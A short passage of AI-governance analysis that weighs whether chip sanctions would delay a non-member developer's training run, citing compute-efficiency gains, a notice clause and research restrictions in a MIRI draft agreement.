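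The value of a delay depends on how the coalition uses it. If sanctions held up the chips in the example by six months, training would end in month 22 instead of month 16. Members could use the extra time to negotiate, or to give four months' notice under Finke's clause and prepare to train again. But if the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the non-member would need only about 58 percent as much after the six months and could go ahead with fewer chips than planned. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft are meant to prevent this, but they would not bind the non-member's own researchers.

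The argument fails if sanctions do not slow the project at all, which is likely when the chips are already running. Sanctions could even speed it up. If a developer were using half its chips for training and half to serve foreign customers, losing those customers would free the second half for training, and a run with two months left could finish in about one.
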